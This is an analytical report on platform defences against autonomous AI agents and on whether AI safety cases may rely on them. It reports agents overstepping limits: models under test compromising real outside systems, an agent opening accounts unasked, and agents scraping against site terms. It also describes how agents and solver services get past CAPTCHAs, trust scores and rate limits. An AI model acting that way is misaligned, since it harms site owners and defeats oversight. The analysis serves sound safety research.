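# Online platforms' defences against autonomous AI agents, and whether AI safety cases should count them

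## Online platforms, AI agents and the idea of outside defences

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as browsing, filling in forms or running code, to complete a task. Many of those tasks involve platforms, meaning websites and online services that outsiders can reach and that their owners defend, such as shops, banks, airlines and code repositories. Platform owners have built defences against spam, fraud and password theft by automated programs for about two decades, and agents now encounter those defences too.

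The developer is the organisation that trains and releases the model inside an agent, and the operator is the company or person who runs the agent and sends its traffic. One company may be both, but a private person can also run an agent on a laptop with a model that somebody else trained. The platform owner usually has no dealings with the developer, but the defences the owner has installed may determine whether an agent's harmful action succeeds.

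### Scrapers, scripted browsers and agents

A bot is any program that sends requests to a website without a person making each one, and AI agents are one kind of bot. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) sorts bots by how much of a browser they use and by what controls them.

The simplest kind is the scraper, which requests a page from a server and receives the raw HTML, the text and markup that a browser turns into the visible page. It does not run JavaScript, the code that many pages need to show a price or open a basket, so it can copy a catalogue but rarely buy anything. Scrapers cost very little to run, so companies that collect training data for language models use them in bulk. A chatbot may also use one to fetch a page that a user asks about.

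A scripted browser is a real browser that a program controls through a tool such as Selenium or Playwright. The page loads in full, and the script clicks, scrolls and types. A programmer writes each step beforehand, so the script often fails when something unforeseen appears, such as a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

Most AI agents use the same browser tools as scripted bots, but with a language model choosing the actions. Given an instruction such as "order the blue pair in size 42", the model reads the page, in some systems from a screenshot, picks an action, checks the result and picks the next one. If the shop has moved a button, the agent can look for it. Some agents control a whole desktop and run on the user's own machine, so their requests come from the same address and device as the user's ordinary browsing. Older bot defences assumed that automation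 was rigid or looked unlike a normal browser, and agents weaken both assumptions.

### How much traffic is automated

By some counts, bots already generate more web traffic than people do. Cloudflare sells hosting and security services, and its network stands in front of more than 20% of the web (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, *Content Independence Day, one year on*). It attributed 57.5% of webpage requests to bots in June 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*). Thales (2026), a French technology group that also sells bot protection, puts the share at 53% for all of 2025, up from 51% the year before.

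The two figures are similar but measure different things, so neither confirms the other. Cloudflare's chart covers only requests that return HTML, as Affiverse's *Cloudflare Bot Data Raises New Questions for Affiliate Attribution* (2026) points out. Bots made 35.2% of all web requests on Cloudflare's network in a week of June 2026 and 35.5% from July to September, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). Their share is probably lower across all requests because a person's browser also requests a page's images, fonts and scripts, while a scraper often takes only the HTML. Thales's figure comes from the applications it defends, and bots concentrate at the logins, checkouts and programming interfaces that customers pay such firms to protect. Nobody has data covering the entire web, so the overall share of bot traffic remains uncertain.

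All these shares are also estimates. Cloudflare scores each request, and according to its *Bot classes*, its public statistics treat scores from 1 to 29 as likely automated and 30 to 99 as likely human. A change in the scoring can therefore change the shares. On 24 September 2026 the bot share of all requests rose by about two percentage points within a day, and it also jumped on that date in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects a change in classification, since bots in unrelated countries had no evident reason to change their behaviour at the same time.

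Headline figures for bot traffic are a poor guide to how much of it comes from AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed the June crossover to AI agents, but Cloudflare's count covers all bots, including search crawlers. TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* describes a Cloudflare review which found that non-AI bots already made about half of webpage requests in 2025. In 2025 data from the security firm HUMAN Security, agents that carry out tasks in a browser made up only about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, and crawlers and scrapers made up nearly all the rest, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*.

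That small share is growing fast. HUMAN Security measured a rise of 7,851% in a year, roughly eightyfold, and Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) calls agents the fastest-growing part of its automated traffic. But a modest number of users can generate a great many requests. A researcher quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* estimates that one question to a research agent may set off some 20 searches.

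### One request, from the network to the checkout

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a pair of running shoes. The agent opens the shop's site, finds the shoes, logs in and pays. The shop can stop the agent at five points.

Every request carries a network address so that the server knows where to send its reply. The shop, or a security company working for it, can refuse requests from addresses with a bad history. It can also set a rate limit, which caps how many requests one address, account or key may make in a given time. Addresses identify visitors only roughly, since many people may share one and a bot's operator may use many. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a site that allows each client 10 requests a second, but allows 100 from an address that seems to serve a group of users. An agent that opens a dozen pages to buy one pair of shoes would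 stay far below both limits.

The site next checks the browser. The opening exchange of an encrypted connection reveals something about the software that started it, and code on the page can read the browser's version, fonts and screen size. The site combines these traits into a fingerprint and compares it with those of known bots. It may also add a CAPTCHA, or a small computation that takes very little computing power for one visitor but a lot for a mass crawler. Other services show no puzzle and instead assign the visit a trust score, a number that estimates whether a person is behind it. Sites have to infer all of this from partial evidence because the visitor controls the machine being checked.

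The shop asks the agent to log in to an account, which lets it tie the agent's actions to a customer and limit or suspend that customer if something goes wrong. But the customer has given the agent the password or logged in beforehand, so the agent passes the check, as it should. A thief with a stolen password would pass too. Thales found that 27% of bot attacks in 2025 targeted programming interfaces, which let software deal with a service directly, and that these attacks often used valid credentials and well-formed requests.

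Permissions inside the application govern what a logged-in account may do. Our customer's account can read only its own orders. It can choose a delivery address, but it cannot set the price of the shoes. The shop's server applies these rules to every request, whether a person or a program sent it. The shop can also hold back a risky step, such as a large payment, until a human approves it. If the rules contain a mistake, for example one that lets a voucher work twice, a bot can exploit it many times before anyone notices.

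The last point is detection afterwards, when staff or software go through the logs, notice an odd pattern of orders, and cancel them or close the account. Some services now do this work during the visit. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe a Cloudflare tool that follows behaviour through a whole session, and report that suspicious behaviour often starts partway through, after a single check at the entrance would have finished. The value of late detection depends on the harm, since a shop can stop a parcel before it leaves the warehouse but cannot retrieve a copied customer database.

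The address and browser checks are mostly meant to identify the kind of visitor, whereas permissions restrict what a visitor can do, whether human or agent. An agent that passes for a human customer may get past a browser check and still be unable to read another customer's orders.

### Why "automated" no longer means "unwanted"

A site owner could once keep a short list of welcome crawlers, mainly Google's, and treat other automation as a nuisance. That rule was never quite right because, as Cloudflare puts it, "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Uptime monitors and accessibility checkers are examples of wanted bots, and the unwanted humans include low-paid workers who solve CAPTCHAs for bots.

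Agents have made the exceptions too common to ignore. Fayolle and colleagues describe site owners who want to block crawlers that gather training data but admit some agents that act for users. A shop has reason to admit these agents because they may make purchases. A person and an agent can also share a single visit. Lee and Elmore give the example of a shopper who browses a site herself and then has an AI assistant check out, so a rule against bots would block a paying customer.

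The security companies disagree about whether most bots are harmful. In *Bad Bots in the Agentic Age*, written for Thales, Chang (2026) attributes 40% of all traffic to bad bots, which would be about three quarters of automated traffic. Cloudflare's *The bot-dominated Internet* says that most automated traffic serves legitimate purposes. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the different traffic each company handles. Both companies also sell tools for sorting good automation from bad, so they have an interest in presenting that sorting as difficult and necessary. The academic account by Fayolle and colleagues still supports them on the main point.

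An online shop that wants AI agents as customers has to relax some of its checks on automation. It then relies more on logins, permissions and monitoring to keep dangerous agents out.

### Three situations the same defences face

An AI agent usually does something its user is allowed to do, such as buying shoes. If a defence blocks the purchase, that is an error, and the shop loses a sale.

In the second case, a person uses an agent to cause harm. Fayolle and colleagues mention ticket scalping and credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on many sites). Because the agent is following harmful instructions, a developer can train the model to refuse them or run a classifier that looks for misuse.

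An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody wanted any harm. For example, the customer might ask only for the lowest price, and the agent might open twenty accounts to collect the discount for new customers. Far more serious cases have occurred. According to TechTarget's *Protecting your business from rogue bots*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in July and August 2026 that models under test had compromised real outside systems without human direction. A filter that searches users' requests for bad intent would find nothing in "get me the lowest price", so the developer has to rely on the model's training and on monitoring what the agent does.

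The shop may be unable to tell these situations apart. A fan's assistant and a scalper's agent can send the same request for the same concert ticket, and differ only in how many tickets they buy or what happens to the tickets later. This makes it hard to judge intent, but ignoring intent can also be an advantage, because a limit of four tickets per account works the same way against a scalper and an agent that has misunderstood its task.

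### Safety cases and defences outside the developer's control

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and researchers now propose them for advanced AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) ties the claim of safety to "a given context of operation". For an agent that browses the web, that context is largely other people's platforms.

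A developer safeguard is a protection that the developer controls. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* lists training a model to refuse harmful prompts, filtering its inputs and outputs, and tracking its use after release. A third-party defence is a protection that someone else runs, usually the platform that the agent visits. The shop's rate limit and permission rules are examples. The developer did not choose them, often cannot inspect them, and cannot keep them in place.

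Defence in depth means using several protections so that harm requires all of them to fail. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found developers adopting this strategy by combining their own safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the 2026 edition also calls for "societal resilience", the ability of society's systems to resist and absorb harm. A shop's fraud checks seem to fit better under that heading.

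If a developer's safeguards miss one harmful action in ten, and a platform's defences miss one in ten of those that reach it, one in a hundred gets through. For this calculation to be right, the platform's miss rate has to hold for the actions that have already got past the developer's safeguards, which may be the ones that look most like ordinary customer behaviour. It also has to hold on the platforms the agent actually visits, including those that have relaxed their checks to let agents in. When a developer argues that an agentic model is safe to release, may the developer count defences that other organisations run, and if so, which ones and on what evidence?

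## Site rules, rate limits and sign-up checks

The simplest way to control bots is to ask them to stay away. Website owners have done this since 1994 with a file called robots.txt (Calvano, *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, 2025). The file sits at the root of a site and lists the pages that particular bots, or all bots, should not visit.

The server does not enforce the list. It does not check whether a visitor has read the file, and it sends a listed page to anyone who requests it. The site's owner therefore has to assume that the bot's operator will read the file and choose to obey it.

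### Who obeys robots.txt

Companies that run AI agents disagree about whether robots.txt applies to page fetchers, programs that load a page because somebody has just asked a chatbot a question. OpenAI says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request. In December 2025 it removed its earlier commitment to comply, according to PPC Land. Perplexity and Google take the same view of their own user-triggered fetchers, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots follow robots.txt.

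The published standard does not settle whether robots.txt applies to fetches that a user triggers, because it sets rules for crawlers and leaves those fetches out. One argument against applying it is that a fetcher acts for one user, as a browser does, and a browser does not consult robots.txt when its user opens a page. But a fetcher passes the page to a program rather than a person, and Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, see this as a possible reason for robots.txt to apply.

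Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports figures from TollBit, a company that licenses publishers' content and monitors bots. About 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached pages that the owners had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and You.com's Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them.

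TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator has not promised to obey such rules. The count also depends on which bots site owners have named in their rules. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. PPC Land notes that a low count for a newer agent may only mean that few sites have a rule against it.

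The European figure may not hold elsewhere. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reports that TollBit's sample of 3,906 publishers included 456 from Europe, and that bots ignored the median European site's rules nearly three times as often as those of North American sites. The European figure is also hard to compare with TollBit's earlier figures, which counted requests rather than fetchers. Bypasses made up 13.26% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025, according to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*, and 30% of AI scrapes in the last quarter, according to Digiday.

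Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues put test pages on two of their own websites, asked AI services about them and logged the requests that arrived. Claude-User had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested the file, so it could not have obeyed any rules in it. The researchers also saw no robots.txt requests from xAI's fetcher, but they could not have recognised one because the fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser. The robots.txt files on both sites allowed every bot, so the experiment tested whether fetchers read the rules but not whether they would obey a ban.

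AI agents can read a site's rules and still break them. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested agents built on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both of which now have successors. The researchers told the agents to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular sites that prohibit scraping in robots.txt or in their terms of service. When the instruction did not mention any rules, five of the six agents almost never refrained from scraping, and the sixth, built on Grok, refrained on 11% of sites. When the researchers added links to both documents, the GPT-5.2 agent opened robots.txt every time but complied on only 14.2% of sites. Pasting the full text into the instruction raised compliance above 70% for the GPT, Claude and Gemini agents.

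Much of this disobedience concerned the terms of service. On 1,024 of the 1,626 sites, the terms prohibited scraping and robots.txt did not. In about 70% of the cases where agents gave a reason for going ahead, they said robots.txt allowed it, and they disregarded the terms. Human volunteers given the same neutral instruction declined to scrape 48.9% of the sites that prohibited it, but also 38.9% of the sites that did not.

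Whether an agent obeys robots.txt depends on its model, its fetching software and its instructions, none of which the platform controls. A developer that listed robots.txt among third-party defences would be counting its own restraint or the operator's.

### Names and addresses

A server can enforce a ban itself by filtering visiting software by name. Web requests normally carry a User-Agent header, a line of text in which the software identifies itself, and the server can refuse any name on its block list. This works even if the software's operator would ignore the ban, but only if the software gives its real name, because it writes the header itself.

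OpenAI and Anthropic give their fetchers distinctive names, so a site can block them. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher identified itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a consent system for agents, Cloudflare documented in August 2025 that Perplexity used undeclared names to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. A name filter can also miss an agent whose operator isn't trying to hide it, because an agent that drives an ordinary copy of Chrome sends Chrome's name. All six agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested got past both robots.txt and a name filter.

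Some site owners use a reverse proxy, a server that screens traffic before it reaches the site. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that these blockers protect against AI crawlers better than robots.txt does, but also have limits. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's blocker has by default kept the training crawlers and agents it recognises off pages with advertisements on newly added sites.

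An IP address is harder to fake than a name, because the server has to send its reply there. Reputation services record which addresses have a history of abuse and which belong to data centres rather than households, and a site can use these records to decide which visitors to refuse or challenge. This assumes that an address's history predicts how its next user will behave, and that real customers seldom browse from data centres.

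The assumption holds for some AI traffic. All of OpenAI's requests to Chen and colleagues' test sites came from one network, owned by Microsoft, and Anthropic's came from two, owned by Google and Amazon. But xAI's 8,286 requests came from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks. Blocking each address after its first request would have stopped only 512 requests, or about 6%. The researchers checked 100 of the requests by hand and traced 62 to internet and phone providers. Blocking those providers' networks would also block their ordinary customers.

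Agents that run on a user's own computer benefit from the good reputation of its IP address. The reputation of cloud agents' addresses varies. Fayolle and colleagues looked up their visitors' addresses in a reputation service, which classed 88% of those used by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent as data-centre addresses and flagged 14% as abusive. For Skyvern, another cloud agent, the figures were 1% and zero. Simple scrapers passed Cloudflare's free bot filter even though they identified themselves as scrapers, probably because the researchers ran them from a university address with a good reputation.

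### Rate limits

A rate limit, by contrast, counts requests without assessing who sends them. One common rule is the token bucket. Each identity (an address, account or key) has a bucket that starts full and holds at most *b* tokens. Each request uses one token, and *r* new tokens arrive per second until the bucket is full. The server refuses requests while the bucket is empty.

In a period of *t* seconds, an identity can use the *b* tokens it may have at the start and the *rt* tokens that arrive in the meantime. It can therefore make at most

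*b* + *rt*

requests. With *b* = 20 and *r* = 1 per second, the most it can make in an hour is 20 + 3,600 = 3,620.

For a scraper that wants a million product pages, this is a serious obstacle. A single identity would need more than eleven days.

An agent might need thirty requests to log in to a shop with a stolen password, open the victim's latest order and redirect the parcel. If the model takes a few seconds to choose each step, the rate limiter adds tokens faster than the agent uses them, so the agent never meets the limit. Even if the agent could send all thirty requests as fast as the server allowed, the limit would delay it by only about ten seconds. A much lower limit could also hold up real customers, because buying shoes may take thirty requests too.

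Asking a visitor to slow down, unlike refusing its requests, works only if the visitor cooperates. A server can ask by sending a Retry-After header, which gives a waiting time. When Chen and colleagues sent one asking for ten seconds, none of the three services they tested waited and then tried again. OpenAI's fetcher retried too early after one type of error and gave up after another, Anthropic's gave up after both, and xAI's sent its usual burst of five to seven overlapping requests.

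Limiting requests also does not limit how many people see a page's content. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each reused a copy of a page fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question, so the site's log showed only one request, however many answers drew on that copy.

The main weakness of a rate limit is that it applies to each identity separately. Someone with *n* identities can make *n*(*b* + *rt*) requests, so with a thousand identities, fetching the million product pages takes about 16 minutes instead of eleven days. How well a limit works therefore depends on how hard it is to get new identities. If a site counts requests by address, the xAI figures suggest that an operator with access to enough networks can use a new address for almost every request.

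### Proof of work

Sites can make new identities harder to create by requiring computation for each one. Anubis, a free open-source program, does this by sending the visitor's browser a puzzle before the site opens. The puzzle uses SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a long number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. In the usual version, the browser has to find an input whose result begins with a set number of zeros. It can only do this by trying one input after another, but the server can check the answer with a single calculation. In hexadecimal, which has sixteen possible digits, four leading zeros take about 65,000 tries on average, and each further zero multiplies that by sixteen.

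The server admits any visitor, human or automated, that returns a correct answer to the puzzle. The site relies on unwanted visitors needing far more answers than welcome ones.

Suppose the puzzle takes one second. A crawler that has to solve it again for each of a million pages uses about 278 hours of processor time. An agent that makes thirty requests solves it once and receives a cookie that admits it for the rest of the visit. The crawler could keep its cookie too, but the site can then count the requests made under that cookie and apply a rate limit.

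Even the crawler's 278 hours would cost only about $14 if a rented processor costs five cents an hour. The greater obstacle for simple scrapers is that the puzzle needs JavaScript, which they do not run. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, every simple scraper failed Anubis and all six agents passed. The fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would probably fail too, since Chen and colleagues saw no sign that any of them runs scripts on a page. Anubis may therefore block a fetcher sent to read one article but admit an agent that can fill in forms and place orders. Anubis's documentation recommends combining it with stronger methods such as fingerprinting.

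### Sign-up checks

A site can raise the cost of an identity further by requiring an account and checking something when the visitor opens it.

In the lightest check, the site emails the visitor a link or code and opens the account once the visitor has used it. This shows that the visitor can read messages sent to the address they gave, but not who they are. Since mailboxes are often free, the check adds little to the cost of a second account.

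A phone check works the same way, but with a text message. The site can allow only one account per number, and numbers usually cost money. The check relies on a person having one or two numbers and on hundreds being expensive to get. It also excludes some honest people, such as those who share a phone.

In a payment check, the site has the card issuer approve a small charge or confirm that the card is valid. The issuer has normally already checked its customer's identity, so the site can rely on that check. A card also leaves a trail that investigators can follow. The weakness is that a stolen card can pass until its owner or the bank notices the theft.

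All these checks test whether the visitor controls a mailbox, a phone number or a card, not whether a human is operating it. An agent with access to its user's inbox can open the confirmation email, as it should if the user wanted the account. Agents can also meet such checks when nobody has asked them to open an account, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did in a 2026 security test that reached real systems.

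Whether a check deters misuse depends on how the cost of an identity compares with what someone can gain from it. If the agent that opens twenty accounts to collect a new-customer discount is after $10 each time, and the shop checks only email, each extra account yields nearly $10 in profit. If the shop allows one discount per payment card, the agent needs twenty cards, and its user probably has two or three. Requiring a phone number would do little to deter someone who expects to steal $5,000 from a single account, because they can easily afford the number.

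### Harms that need volume

These defences work best when harm requires many requests or accounts. Spammers, for example, earn very little per message and need to reach thousands of people, so a limit on messages per account, together with a phone check, can make spam unprofitable. Buying up concert tickets and posting fake reviews also take many accounts.

If a site allows five wrong password guesses an hour on an account, an attacker with a list of a million common passwords needs almost 23 years to try them all. A more capable model cannot try them any faster, although it might choose better guesses. The same limit does little against credential stuffing, which needs only one try per account. To limit that, the site has to count attempts across accounts, which requires recognising that they come from the same source.

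Rate limits also protect the server. According to Chen and colleagues, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that AI bots accounted for about 35% of page views but more than 65% of the most resource-intensive requests. A site can cap that load without knowing the bots' purpose, as long as it can group their requests.

An agent may need only one account and a few dozen requests to upload one malicious file or copy one customer's medical record, so a limit loose enough for ordinary customers will not stop it.

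## CAPTCHAs and trust scores

To stop an agent that needs only a few dozen requests, a site has to judge the visitor as well as count its requests. One way to judge a visitor is with a CAPTCHA, which Luis von Ahn and colleagues described in 2003, when software still struggled to read distorted letters.

Most sites get their CAPTCHA from a provider such as Google or hCaptcha. The provider's code displays a puzzle on the page. If the visitor solves it, the provider gives the browser a token, a string of characters that serves as a receipt, which the browser passes to the site. The site's server then checks with the provider that the token is valid. A valid token shows that somebody or something solved the puzzle, but not who did it or where.

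### From puzzles to scores

The first version of Google's reCAPTCHA asked every visitor to type distorted words. The second checked other signals first and showed image puzzles only when those signals were inconclusive. It let about half of users pass with a single click, according to *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018). The third version, launched in that announcement, gives the site a score instead of showing the visitor a puzzle.

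One reason for the change was the burden on people. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) estimates that users spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA over 13 years, worth at least $6.1 billion in wages. Its participants rated the checkbox 77 out of 100 for usability and the image puzzles 59. Shops also lose sales when customers give up at a puzzle.

Puzzles have also become worse at distinguishing people from programs. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of simulated puzzle. Five of the models read distorted text correctly in more than 97% of attempts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% across the ten kinds, but only 55.5% on puzzles that required clicking icons in a given order. A provider can make its puzzles harder, but more people will then fail them too.

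### How a score becomes a decision

Suppose our shop uses reCAPTCHA v3 at its checkout. While the customer browses, Google's script collects signals in the background about the customer's browser and behaviour. Google does not publish the full formula. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, say that the formula also draws on the customer's past contact with suspicious sites.

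When the customer presses "pay", the script obtains a token, which the shop's server sends to Google. Google returns a score from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely a legitimate interaction). The shop compares the score with a threshold it chooses. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* documentation suggests starting at 0.5.

The shop admits the customer if the score is above the threshold. Otherwise, it can refuse the order or ask for something more, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. Google recommends measures such as a second check at login and a closer look at risky transactions, rather than simply blocking low scores. Liu also suggests combining the score with information that Google cannot see, such as a customer's past orders.

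The scale has eleven levels, but according to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*, only four are available to a site without a billing account: 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. For such a site, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same effect. A new site's scores may also shift during the first seven days, so Google suggests monitoring them for a while before acting on them.

### Choosing the threshold

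A higher threshold keeps out more bots but turns away more customers. Let *L* be the cost of refusing a genuine customer, *H* the cost of admitting a harmful visit, and *p* the probability that a visit is harmful. Refusing the visit makes sense when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

If a lost sale costs the shop $5 and an abused new-customer discount costs it $10, the shop should refuse visits that are more than one-third likely to be harmful. If a false login could cost $5,000, the cut-off falls to about 0.1%. Asking for a second check instead of refusing the visit reduces *L*, the expected loss from a genuine customer, because most customers will complete the check and stay. The shop can therefore justify challenging many more visits than it could justify refusing.

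The shop has to estimate *p* from its own records of how often visits with a given score turned out to be fraudulent, because the score itself is not *p*. Friendly Captcha, which sells a rival product, warns that a score is neither a guaranteed probability that the visitor is human nor proof of intent.

Survey researchers use reCAPTCHA to keep bots out of their data, and some have published figures on participants' scores. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), 15 of about 1,800 American participants and one of about 1,800 in Britain scored below 0.5. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) used a stricter threshold of 0.7, and 2.7% of its roughly 1,000 participants fell below it.

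Some of these low scorers may have been people. *A Bilingual Dataset for Testing Web Probing in the US and India* notes that using certain browsers or disabling JavaScript can lead to a low score. Bots can also score well. In the 2025 survey, 16 participants followed an instruction in white text that people could not see, and only two of them had low scores. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* found that reCAPTCHA caught about half of the fraudulent responses to a 2023 survey.

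In early 2026, Rilla and colleagues measured the trust scores of nine AI agent set-ups. Each completed the same survey 40 times, with instructions to answer as a person would. Three set-ups scored above 0.5 in every run, two never did, and the other four failed to in between 8% and 60% of runs. The average failure rate across all nine was 34%. A Cloudflare check at the survey's entrance stopped none of them, but the researchers had already excluded another agent that it stopped in a pilot.

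Suppose a shop receives 9,000 visits from people and 1,000 from agents. If people fail as often as the American participants did, and agents as often as those nine set-ups, then at a threshold of 0.5 the shop would refuse about 75 people and 340 agents, and admit the other 660 agents. At a threshold of 0.7, with the 2025 survey's failure rate, it would refuse about 240 people. Real shops will see different rates, because paid survey participants and nine chosen set-ups do not represent their visitors.

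### Solver services and agents against four defences

Bot operators can also pay a solver service to get past a CAPTCHA. The service sells valid tokens, which it obtains with hired workers, software or both. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) examined seven such services, which each attract 190,000 to 1.2 million users a month and charge $0.10 to $5 per thousand solutions. At those prices, a puzzle adds at most half a cent to the cost of a fake account that earns its owner a $10 discount.

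The researchers built seven login pages and protected them with four widely used products, in easier and harder or visible and invisible versions. Each service made 100 attempts at every page it supported. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the provider's server accepted the token and, for reCAPTCHA v3, gave a score above 0.5.

| Defence | What the visitor meets | Services that support it | Successful attempts |
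|---|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha, easy | Image puzzle | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard | Harder image puzzle | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | Background check, checkbox or image puzzle | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | Background check, sometimes with a checkbox | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Background score only | 7 of 7 | 0–63%, average 23% |

The puzzles did not stop the solver services, though one service had trouble with the hard hCaptcha puzzles. Ousat and colleagues suggest that reCAPTCHA v3 did better because it scores the session that produced the token, and a solver service's session has little history. Removing the puzzle is not enough on its own, since Turnstile has no puzzle either and the services passed it every time.

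The average pass rate of 23% also makes reCAPTCHA v3 look stronger than it is. Three services never passed, but the best one passed 63% of the time. If its attempts were independent, it would succeed within two tries 86% of the time. A site that relies on the score must therefore also limit retries.

Ousat and colleagues then tested eight AI agents. Of the six they ran in standard form, with 20 attempts at each page, only one passed reCAPTCHA v3 consistently. Manus, a commercial agent, passed nothing. Perplexity's Comet declined to fill in the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. This refusal was a developer safeguard, and it depended on the task. In the study by Rilla and colleagues, Comet completed all 40 of its surveys and passed reCAPTCHA v3 each time.

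The researchers tested what the score depends on by running each of four agents, unchanged, in different browser sessions. Sessions without the signs of an established browser and account scored 0.1, while sessions with them scored between 0.7 and 1.0 whenever the agent finished logging in. An AI agent controlled every session, so these signs do not prove that a person is present.

The choice of language model made no difference to the score. Across two agents run with four models each, the share of logins completed ranged from 55% to 99%, but every completed login scored at least 0.9. The other logins failed because the agent did not finish the form. A higher threshold would not have helped, because genuine users score in the same range. Once a session had the signs of an established user, reCAPTCHA v3 also added no measurable cost to each further attempt.

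These results come from the researchers' own test pages and from Chrome on desktop computers, and Google can change its scoring at any time. But they concern reCAPTCHA v3, the most common of the four products. Ousat and colleagues found it on 67% of the 35,786 home pages that used at least one of the four, though some of these sites may load the script without acting on its score.

### Checking how a task is done

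A site can also look at how a visitor reaches an answer. Fayolle and colleagues fingerprinted agents on a honeysite, a website built to record automated visitors. Other researchers instead give people and agents the same task and compare their steps.

Song and colleagues repeated eight of their ten kinds of puzzle, this time counting a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle properly. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate under this rule, at 45.0%, down from 71.3%. The researchers wrote these rules for simulated puzzles, so the results do not give the pass rate on any live service. Both models now have successors.

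*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) applies the same idea to psychological tests. Three of the researchers work for Roundtable, which sells a product for telling humans from bots. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* calls the set of tasks CogCAPTCHA30, because the set combines the original CAPTCHA with 29 tasks from cognitive psychology. In one task, the player draws cards from four decks with different risks. The researchers record the player's winnings, but also how often the player stays with a deck after a win or leaves it after a loss.

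A classifier that used only such measures of process reached an AUC of 0.88 on tasks where people and agents performed equally well. Given one random human session and one random agent session, it would rank the human session as more human 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A site that used the classifier would still have to choose a threshold and accept that some people would be classified as agents and some agents as people.

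The researchers also tested how well models could imitate people on three of the tasks. Standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed as human to the classifier in at most 20% of sessions. Centaur, a model trained on 10.7 million human decisions, passed in 44%. The researchers also trained models to match the traits the classifier measured. These models passed in 66% of sessions on average, and the best of them passed in 90.5%. Their average pass rate fell to 39% when the classifier used traits left out of the training, and to 20% on a different task.

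A process test therefore works best while the people who train agents do not know what it measures, and its designers may have to keep changing it. The human data came from a fairly small group, and the imitation experiments covered only text-based decisions. Online shops also cannot ask customers to play a card game before they pay. Roundtable's product watches ordinary behaviour in the background, which is a different and possibly harder problem than scoring a set task.

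### What the sellers offer

Google announced a successor to reCAPTCHA in April 2026, in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026). Google says a site can now set separate rules for people, bots and AI agents, based on the risk score, the type of automation and the agent's identity. When a visit looks fraudulent, the site can also show a QR code that requires a human to take part. Google calls this challenge "AI-resistant", but the announcement includes no test of it against agents.

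Zhen also writes that "friction kills conversion" and that most users will see no challenge. An agent whose session earns a high score might therefore never be shown the QR code. Existing customers keep their current set-up, and Ousat and colleagues say the scoring process they tested continues under the new name.

Roundtable proposes watching behaviour more closely. Its *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five background checks, each on 150 automated sessions, a third of them from AI agents. The checks caught between 33% and 87% of the sessions, and Roundtable's own product caught the most. But the company did not measure how often each check flagged real people, so a product that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%.

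Academic researchers Ousat and colleagues recommend tying trust to a device or account that an attacker cannot transfer. This approach is related to credentials that prove a person is present.

### What a pass is evidence of

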